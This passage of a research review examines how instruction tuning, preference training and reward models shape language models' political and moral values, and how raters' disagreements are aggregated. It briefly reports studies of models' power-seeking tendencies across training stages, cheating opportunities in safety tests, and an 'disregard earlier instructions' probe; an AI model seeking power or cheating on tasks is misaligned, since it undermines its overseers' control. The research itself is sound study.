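Preference training with DPO reversed what the model had learned from instruction tuning. According to the paper, DPO moves a model only partway toward the preferred stance if the model rarely expressed that stance before. This fits the immigration result, but on abortion, the share of answers expressing opposition rose by 0.90, so the model ended up opposing abortion in at least nine out of ten answers.

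Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to their formulas. PPO's penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. SimPO trains the model only to favor the preferred answer by a fixed margin, and changes it little after that. However, they used the recommended settings for each method, so DPO's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was 20 times that of the other two. The higher rate, rather than the method itself, may explain some of the contrast in the table.

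PPO doesn't always preserve earlier stances either. When the researchers started from a model tuned on Alpaca and labelled opposition as preferred, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The paper reports the same magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in this experiment, presumably by mistake, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. How far PPO shifts a model's stances seems to depend on the model's starting point.

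### Undoing an opinion the model has learned

Instruction tuning might set values because it is the first training the model gets as an assistant, or because imitating examples overwrites opinions more easily than learning from comparisons does. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the order of the training stages and the balance of opinion in the data.

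One study used OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. The researchers built eleven training sets from these questions, varying the share of examples with one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They instruction-tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained some of the resulting models further with DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to one question against each other) or both.

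If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives the first and second group's usual answer, its agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

A model that copies a 70/30 mixture should score 0.7, but Liu and colleagues found that the models favored the majority more strongly than that, on average, after every sequence of stages. Counting only each model's top answer would produce such a result by itself, but they also found it when they used the full probabilities. This is surprising for instruction tuning, whose training objective favors matching the frequencies in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models had learned to reason before answering. Nobody has yet run a version of this experiment for pretraining.

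The researchers then tried to remove an opinion. They started with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of instruction tuning brought each version to an even score when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models near their starting scores, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even score. Sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance from some starting scores with any mixture of answers.

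Instruction tuning seems to affect a model's opinions more than preference training does because it replaces opinions the model has already learned, and not only because it comes first. Developers who ran another round of instruction tuning after preference training could expect it to replace many of the model's earlier opinions.

An opinion that later training has replaced can still affect how easily a model changes its answers. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. They compared models that had been trained in two stages and ended up agreeing with Democrats. Those with a neutral first stage switched on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for those that had favored Democrats from the start. A survey of the models' default answers would not reveal this difference.

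Tam looked for leftover partisanship inside the finished Llama assistant. Tam used a classifier trained on tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Democratic from Republican text. Across 84 prompts, activity along this direction varied less in the assistant than in the base model, with a range of 0.40 compared with 1.75. But the direction was still present, and earlier work had used it to make the assistant's writing more partisan. Tam concludes that training hides partisanship without removing it. However, an assistant needs information about each party's views to summarise both sides, so the direction may represent that information rather than a suppressed opinion of the model's own. Tam also derived the direction from the assistant, so the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship.

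### When preference training does set a disposition

If the content of preference pairs matters, pairs that compare good and bad conduct should change a model more than pairs that compare writing styles. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, reports such a case. In the test, the model reads a user message that says a coin flip will decide between a harmless and a harmful task, and the message stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, but many assistants give a higher probability to the result that leads to the harmless task.

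OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct showed almost no such preference as a base model or after instruction tuning, but developed one at the DPO stage. OLMo 3 32B Think, a related reasoning model, went through the same sequence of stages and never developed it. The Instruct model's DPO pairs consisted of ranked chat answers, while the Think model's consisted of reasoning from a strong model ranked above reasoning from a weak one. Nguyen argues that the results differed because only the chat pairs reflected differences in how an assistant behaves. The comparison can't rule out other causes, since it covers just two models and their other training data also differed.

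The test is also unusual in measuring what the model expects the user's message to contain. During instruction tuning, the assistant might have learned to prefer harmless tasks, and DPO might then have spread that preference to the model's predictions about users. Nguyen cites a similar finding about models' ability to recognise their own writing. Instruction tuning confined that ability to the assistant's replies, and DPO extended it beyond them.

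Later training stages can also both strengthen and weaken a disposition. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 on 76 tasks and counted answers that showed instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as power that are useful for almost any goal. The share was 25% after instruction tuning and 38% after DPO. It reached 46% during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, but fell to 12% (9 tasks) in the final model. With so few tasks, chance may account for some of the smaller changes. Still, training on problems with checkable answers appears to have changed behavior that the rewards did not measure.

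### What the reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the reward model keeps values from that earlier model.

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to a question, and the scores are then ranked. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A model based on Llama, which the same developer had trained on the same preferences, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

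The 2026 paper tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers scored words from lists that psychologists had compiled, not the whole vocabulary. One list covered agency (individual achievement and independence), and another covered communion (relationships with other people).

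For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

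Both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To trace the difference further back, Christian and colleagues turned the mathematics of preference training around. Solving the formula for its ideal end point gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

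$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. Any two language models can thus define a reward, even if nobody trained one from the other. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever say can produce enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted each token by its average probability:

$$s(y)=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

"Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens when the probabilities $p$ and $q$ came from small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, respectively. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters from the two families. The researchers found the same split between agency and communion words in the probabilities of two small base models, so it was present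 before instruction tuning.

They also trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Training on roughly 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset largely removed it. Even then, a reward model based on Qwen differed from both. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

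The answers were single words, and Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models, so the effect on ordinary replies remains an inference. The inference is plausible, since answers of up to nine tokens had shown similar patterns in the 2025 study. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias with full answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from the language model they were built on, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did.

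If a developer builds the assistant and its reward model from the same base model, that model's leanings can affect both which answers the assistant is likely to produce before preference training and which of those answers the reward model scores highly. More preference data can reduce the effect on scoring, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves some of the effect on the assistant's answers.

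### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures a different kind of value, the balance between honesty and kindness. In its scenarios, someone asks what a speaker thought of a cake, a poem or a presentation. The researchers tell the model the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks. People who want to be both honest and kind often say that a one-star cake was "not amazing".

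The researchers fitted a psychological theory of politeness to these choices. It assumes that speakers favor remarks with a high total value,

$$U=\omega_{\mathrm{inf}}U_{\mathrm{inf}}+\omega_{\mathrm{soc}}U_{\mathrm{soc}}+\omega_{\mathrm{pre}}U_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The first term is high if the listener can work out the true rating, and the second is high if the listener ends up believing the rating was good. The third is high if the remark makes the speaker look the way they want to look, for example both kind and honest. The weights $\omega$ show how much each aim matters. A high weight on information would make "terrible" more likely for the one-star cake.

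Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in all. Training on UltraFeedback led the models to give more weight to information, while training on HH-RLHF generally led them to give more weight to the listener's feelings. Most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of preference training. With both datasets and both methods, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, and less to the impression it made. The researchers conclude that the choice of base model may matter more than the choice of feedback.

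"Base model" is misleading here, because Qwen and Llama had both already received their makers' instruction tuning and preference training. The lasting difference between them could come from that training as easily as from pretraining. All the PPO runs also used the same reward model, which its developers had trained partly on both datasets. The choice of dataset could affect these runs only through the prompts and a short round of instruction tuning, so this half of the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect of feedback.

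### Does feedback decide a model's values?

Feedback may play the main role in shaping models' values. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of models' answers to Swiss political questions, cites evidence that base models start near the political centre and that instruction tuning moves them left. It regards training on human preferences as the leading explanation for why different companies' models give similar answers. Chinese and Western models agreed when asked in German, which the paper takes as evidence against the idea that differences in pretraining text explain the models' answers.

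Ceron and colleagues found, by contrast, that the political stances of most base models already correlated with those in their pretraining text. The two findings may be compatible. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that base models spread their answers almost evenly over survey options, which would place them near the centre of a political scale whatever their leanings. Instruction tuning could then make an existing lean visible. Shared feedback practices could explain the agreement between companies, but so could instruction data written by the same few models.

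Feedback can also reach a model through its instruction data. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, and it often declined to give opinions. When Bhatia and colleagues tuned Llama on GPT-3.5's conversations, Llama became neutral within a few hundred steps, without any feedback training itself. In such cases, instruction tuning sets the new model's default, but the people who rated an older model's responses may have helped decide what that default is.

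This can happen even if nobody includes opinions in the data. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political or religious leanings answer questions on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models leaned in their teachers' direction in every combination tested, even when trained only on mathematics.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, but Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for two large commercial ones. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only instruction tuning, then compared them with the released models. Each pair behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat on programming tasks, and a sample of 50,000 user prompts. The tests covered safety, not opinions on immigration,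 and the researchers do not extend the claim to other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

Even when instruction tuning is known to cause a trait, the trait can be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that deleting examples of unwanted behaviour from the instruction data often worked surprisingly poorly. One possible reason is that examples with no visible sign of a trait may still carry it, as the transfer of opinions through mathematics answers suggests.

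The finding that preference training changes stances only modestly comes from two public datasets and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Liu and colleagues experimented at the same scale. The estimate that about 100,000 comparisons largely remove an inherited bias is based on even smaller models and a single pair of values, although the difference between Llama and Gemma also appears in much larger models.

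Companies may train on preference data in which the preferred and rejected answers differ much more in their values. For example, if a company tells its raters to reject any answer that takes a side on abortion, the preferred and rejected answers will differ widely on that point. The experiments with DPO suggest that such data could change a model's default judgement almost completely. How strongly feedback shapes a commercial assistant's values therefore depends on what its raters were asked to compare, and companies rarely publish this in detail.

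## Whose judgements human feedback records

Researchers have documented several collections of ratings much more fully than those behind commercial assistants. These collections are the best source of information on who the raters are, what instructions they get and how often they agree.

### Recruitment and instructions

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that 115 people compared answers for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used, and that 28 of those people supplied most of the comparisons. Newer collections have tried to gather judgements from more people.

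For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website for research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. The sample included 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on what makes an answer good.

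Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, collected the larger Community Alignment dataset in 2025. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. Raters chose the best of four answers and explained many of their choices. The researchers told them to rely on their own opinion: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Some tasks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the request. The researchers removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed these or other quality checks.

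| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Even the broader collections miss most of the world's people. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment's raters also needed to know some English, because the task instructions were in English.

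Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer everyday requests and sorted the answers by two pairs of values that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One pair contrasts traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular ones, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with self-expression. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned traditional, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and the researchers used this method for the Community Alignment dataset.

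They also tested how much the answers on offer affect training. GPT-4o relabelled PRISM's conversations, always choosing the answer closer to a given value. After DPO towards traditional values on PRISM's original answers, a small Llama model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with the same model before DPO. With the more varied answers, it did so in 81%. The experiment shows that raters with strong and consistent views may have little effect on a model if the answers on offer all express similar values. It does not show what any human group wants, because GPT-4o supplied the preferences.

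### What happens to disagreement

HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one person rate each prompt, so they can't show directly whether another rater would have chosen differently. Datasets with several raters per item show that disagreement is normal. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did not all agree on the rating.

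Developers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote or averaging. Ali and colleagues compared several methods by training models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by 24 percentage points, averaging by 23 and majority vote by 16. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4 points, but this also discarded most of the data. The comparison between averaging and majority vote is more informative because both turn several ratings into one. A majority vote ignores a strong objection from one rater in three, which an average would still reflect.

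Some apparent disagreement comes from forcing raters to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted. The researchers argue that such answers often reflect different but legitimate viewpoints. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

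However, the 79% figure is weak evidence for that explanation. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure shows that people find many answers good enough, which a forced choice hides, but it doesn't show that those answers belong to distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints.

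Sometimes another model does the rating. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, the other dataset that Bhatia and colleagues tested. Coyne calls ratings by models a major new trend and cites early studies in which they worked about as well as human ratings and cost much less. Developers rarely disclose what share of their ratings comes from models, so it is hard to say how common the practice is for commercial assistants.

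A model that rates answers applies what it learned from its own training text and earlier raters. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, designers write principles and a model judges which answer follows them better. The designers decide that answers should be harmless, for instance, but the model's training largely determines what it counts as harm. When the public is divided, a model's single rating can match only one side. As one would expect, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models were less likely to agree with a given human rater on texts that divided the raters.

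### How far groups differ

To compare countries, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country but were distributed similarly across countries. When the researchers scored 21 models on the same requests, nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

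Some of the variation within countries must be due to chance. Each person saw about 14 requests that tested these values, or roughly seven for each pair of values if the two pairs were equally common, so someone who chose answers at random could end up some way from the middle. People may also have chosen the clearer or friendlier answer without thinking about its values, which would make countries look more alike. Questions about abortion or religion would probably divide countries more than a request for a wedding toast does.

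PRISM included more contentious subjects, and its participants' favorite models differed by region. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were noisy. Participants rated refusals lower, which supports the suggestion that preference training can make a model take sides simply by discouraging refusals. But refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

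Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from PRISM's US sample, found the model that those people rated highest, and checked how other people had rated it. Models chosen only by men tended to suit the whole sample less well than models chosen by a representative group. When only white people chose, the average rating across the whole sample went up, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

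Ali and colleagues found that different groups rated the same answers differently. Men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than average scores. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A rater's gender or politics is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer.

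### Training on another group's ratings

Differences between raters affect a model's values only if training passes them on to the model. Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on women's ratings gave answers 3.5 percentage points less toxic than copies trained on men's ratings did. Copies trained on liberals' ratings gave answers about five points more emotionally aware than copies trained on conservatives' ratings did, and the gap between copies trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar.

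Changing the pool of raters changed the model only modestly. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings had reduced toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the men's and women's models. The direction of the differences would make sense if ratings from groups that were harder to please led to more improvement, but the study did not test this. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so the way it rates emotional awareness may have affected the results.

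The effects did not clearly spread to other qualities. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. Training on the political and ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity.

A group's opinions might still pass to a model through the group's ratings of neutral conversations, much as political leanings passed through mathematics answers in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Researchers tested this in a small, informal experiment with PRISM, using about 600 pairs of answers from each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico). All the pairs came from conversations in which participants could talk about anything. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs, then compared each copy's answers to GlobalOpinionQA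 with those of all four countries.

No copy was reliably closer to its own raters' country than to the others. All four matched American and British opinion (similarity of about 0.74) better than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72), presumably because of the model's earlier training. The copy trained on Chilean ratings matched Chilean opinion slightly less well than that of the other countries on average, though this could be due to chance. The copies differed slightly in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier that tried to tell their texts apart was right only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

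The experiment was too small to rule out transfer in a large model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons. There is also reason to expect transfer through ratings to be weaker than what Liu and colleagues found. Their opinionated models wrote every word of the answers that the smaller models imitated, whereas a rater only chooses between two answers written by someone else. If neither answer is about politics, that choice may reveal almost nothing about the rater's politics.

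### The opinions that reward models favor

A reward model scores every answer during training, so the opinions reflected in its scores may matter more than those of any one rater. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) gave seven open reward models survey questions and recorded the score each model assigned to each option. Yang converted the scores to percentages, as if they were a population's answers, and compared them with the answers of groups in OpinionQA and PRISM.

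How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, similarity to all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the seven models had similar rankings of which groups they matched better and worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

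This is surprising if reward models simply pass on their raters' views to assistants, since Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's further-trained models resembled liberal, well-educated people. But Yang's results may have the same flaw as the early survey results for base models. A reward model that gives all options similar scores will seem to match groups whose answers are evenly spread, such as people with low incomes and political moderates. The finding about education is also less secure because rankings of education groups were less consistent across reward models (0.42) than rankings of income groups (0.91).

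Yang then added descriptions of a person to the prompts to see whether a reward model could judge on behalf of a particular group. This had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the description. Developers therefore can't count on such descriptions to correct a reward model's leanings. These results date mostly from 2024, and newer reward models may respond better. The study also can't separate the raters' opinions from those a reward model inherits from the language model it was built on.

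### Three roles for a rater

Whether a narrow pool of raters is a problem depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence about a fact, and speaking with authority for a public. The fact can be about the world, such as whether a medical answer is correct, or about a community, such as what its members find offensive.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to quote a song lyric containing a slur. The developer asks 100 raters, depending on their role, either whether the assistant should quote it or whether the quotation would be offensive or harmful. Seventy see no problem and 30 object.

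| The rater's role | Suitable raters | What the 30 objections mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who can predict what the designers would decide | Errors, if the designers would allow the quotation |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | An estimate that about 30% of the community objects |
| Evidence about harm | People with relevant experience or expertise | Possibly the best-informed answers |
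| Authority for a public | A random and representative group | Votes that count but lose under majority rule |

A developer can reasonably remove raters for disagreeing with it if it wants them to extend its own judgement, but not if it wants to learn what a community thinks. OpenAI used raters to extend its judgement when it built InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions in a chat room and tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In its 2022 work, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as seeking evidence.

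Real projects often mix the roles. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters agree so little. Mixing roles can also obscure who is responsible for a model's values. For example, a company could select raters who share its views and then say that the public chose the values.

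PRISM and Community Alignment asked for personal opinions, so their ratings are evidence of what the participants prefer. According to Coyne, these ratings would have authority only if the raters represented a public and a developer agreed to be bound by their choices. Coyne recommends giving raters that authority on political controversies and leaving matters such as tone to the designers' own judgement, with separate ratings for each kind of question. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal does not settle who should decide when these ratings conflict, for example when a more helpful answer is also more offensive. But developers who combine all the ratings into a single score already make that decision, Coyne points out, usually without saying so.

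### Delphi and its critics

A dispute over Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts, shows what can happen when evidence about people's opinions looks like authority. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that they compiled from crowdsourced datasets. Delphi answered "It's wrong" to "killing a bear", "It's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child", and "It's wrong" to "killing a bear to please a child". On new examples from the same collection, it matched the crowd's judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. These matches were scored as correct, so a prejudice that the crowd shared would count as a right answer. A public demonstration received more than four million queries.

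Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, one that predicts what people would judge. Talat and colleagues, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that averaged opinion had become ethical guidance. They argued that even a diverse and representative collection of judgements would only help to describe people's morals, whereas a model that generates moral judgements "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". They also found signs that the developers had gone beyond description. The original Delphi paper listed "judge" as a stage of a machine ethics system, and it highlighted answers that three of its authors considered approximately correct. Checking answers against the authors' own moral views makes sense for a moral adviser, but predictions of what people would judge should be compared with people's actual judgements.

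In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues still describe Delphi as predicting people's judgements, but they present it as only part of an ethical system. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics must work "from both ends", so that common moral judgements can correct a theory and principles of justice can overrule popular beliefs. Delphi supplies the common judgements, which the researchers acknowledge are biased and inconsistent. They argue, however, that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so leaving them without moral training is not a neutral choice.

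This reply answers the charge that Delphi's developers mistook popular opinion for the whole of ethics, but it does less to answer the objection about the model's effect on its users. "It's wrong" is phrased as a verdict and doesn't mention the people whose opinion it predicts. "Most of the people we asked would call this wrong" would describe opinion, and a survey could check it, though some users would probably still treat it as advice. The two sides still disagree about whether a model should give moral verdicts at all, and more representative raters would not settle that.

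## How differing judgements are combined and narrowed to one answer

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training it on raters who disagree turns their conflicting choices into one ranking. With only two possible answers, the majority's favorite ranks first, but with three or more, the answer that most raters like best can rank below another. Training the language model towards high scores then tends to make it give the top-scoring answer almost every time, even when that answer led only narrowly, and it can almost stop giving answers that many raters preferred.

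### Counting pairwise wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to raters who differ ranks options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores an option by how often it beats the others in all voters' pairwise comparisons. The result follows from how reward models learn. Training adjusts the scores until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the raters' choices as well as it can, and at the best fit every option $a$ satisfies

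$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The right side sums these shares over all the other options, which gives the Borda count apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The left side is the reward model's prediction of the same sum. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

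*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people who rank three colours. Each person compares every pair once.

| Raters | Ranking | Wins for red | Wins for blue | Wins for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| All 5 | | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Three out of five people rank blue first, and blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red has more wins in total, because everybody prefers it to green. If the reward model gives blue a score of 0, the best-fitting scores for red and green are about 0.31 and −1.24. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. This happens because each colour has a single score, and red's score also has to fit its five-to-nil win over green.

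Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two and get the higher score. Including an option that nobody ranks first can change which of the others wins. This matters for language models because developers choose which answers the raters compare.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who favor blue pretended to like green more than red, red would drop to five wins and blue would come first with six.

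The Borda count rewards answers that few people rank last, which may help explain why assistants so often present both sides of an issue. Suppose 40% of raters rank first an answer that supports immigration, 40% one that opposes it, and 20% a balanced one. If everyone in the first two groups ranks the balanced answer second, it beats each of the others by 60% to 40%.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. If raters compared red with blue far more often than either with green, blue would come first. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists other differences from an election. Voters usually rank a fixed set of candidates, whereas each rater sees a few of infinitely many possible answers, and the reward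 model must also score answers that nobody has rated. A 2026 review, An and Du's *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treats the Borda result as established, but it is still safer to read the result as describing an ideal case than as predicting how a particular reward model will behave.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

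Suppose the information makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, but raters reject the information in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers correctly by average benefit, however many comparisons there are.

The same problem arises even when raters never disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a model's possible strategies as the candidates and users' requests as the voters. A strategy that is slightly worse on most requests and far better on a few can have the highest total benefit but still lose most comparisons. In the worst case, the shortfall in benefit grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free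 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers need human scores as well as rankings.

Scores also have problems, because people use rating scales differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if a few people hold extreme ones. Comparisons lose little when disagreement comes only from random errors that affect all options in the same way, because the Borda ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit.

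Disagreement can also come from the raters' instructions. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't told which of the two each rater was judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% with only the harmlessness data and 25.1% with both.

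They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range widens when the raters' choices conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of this range reduced the rate to 13.4% in the best case, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train assistants with them. The method shows where raters disagree, but a developer must still decide what to do about it. Using the lowest score makes sense for harmful requests, but on a political question it would penalise any answer that divides the raters.

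### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose among options at random. Let $M(a,b)$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $\pi$, which gives each option a probability, is maximal if

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,M(a,b)\,\pi'(b)\geq 0$$

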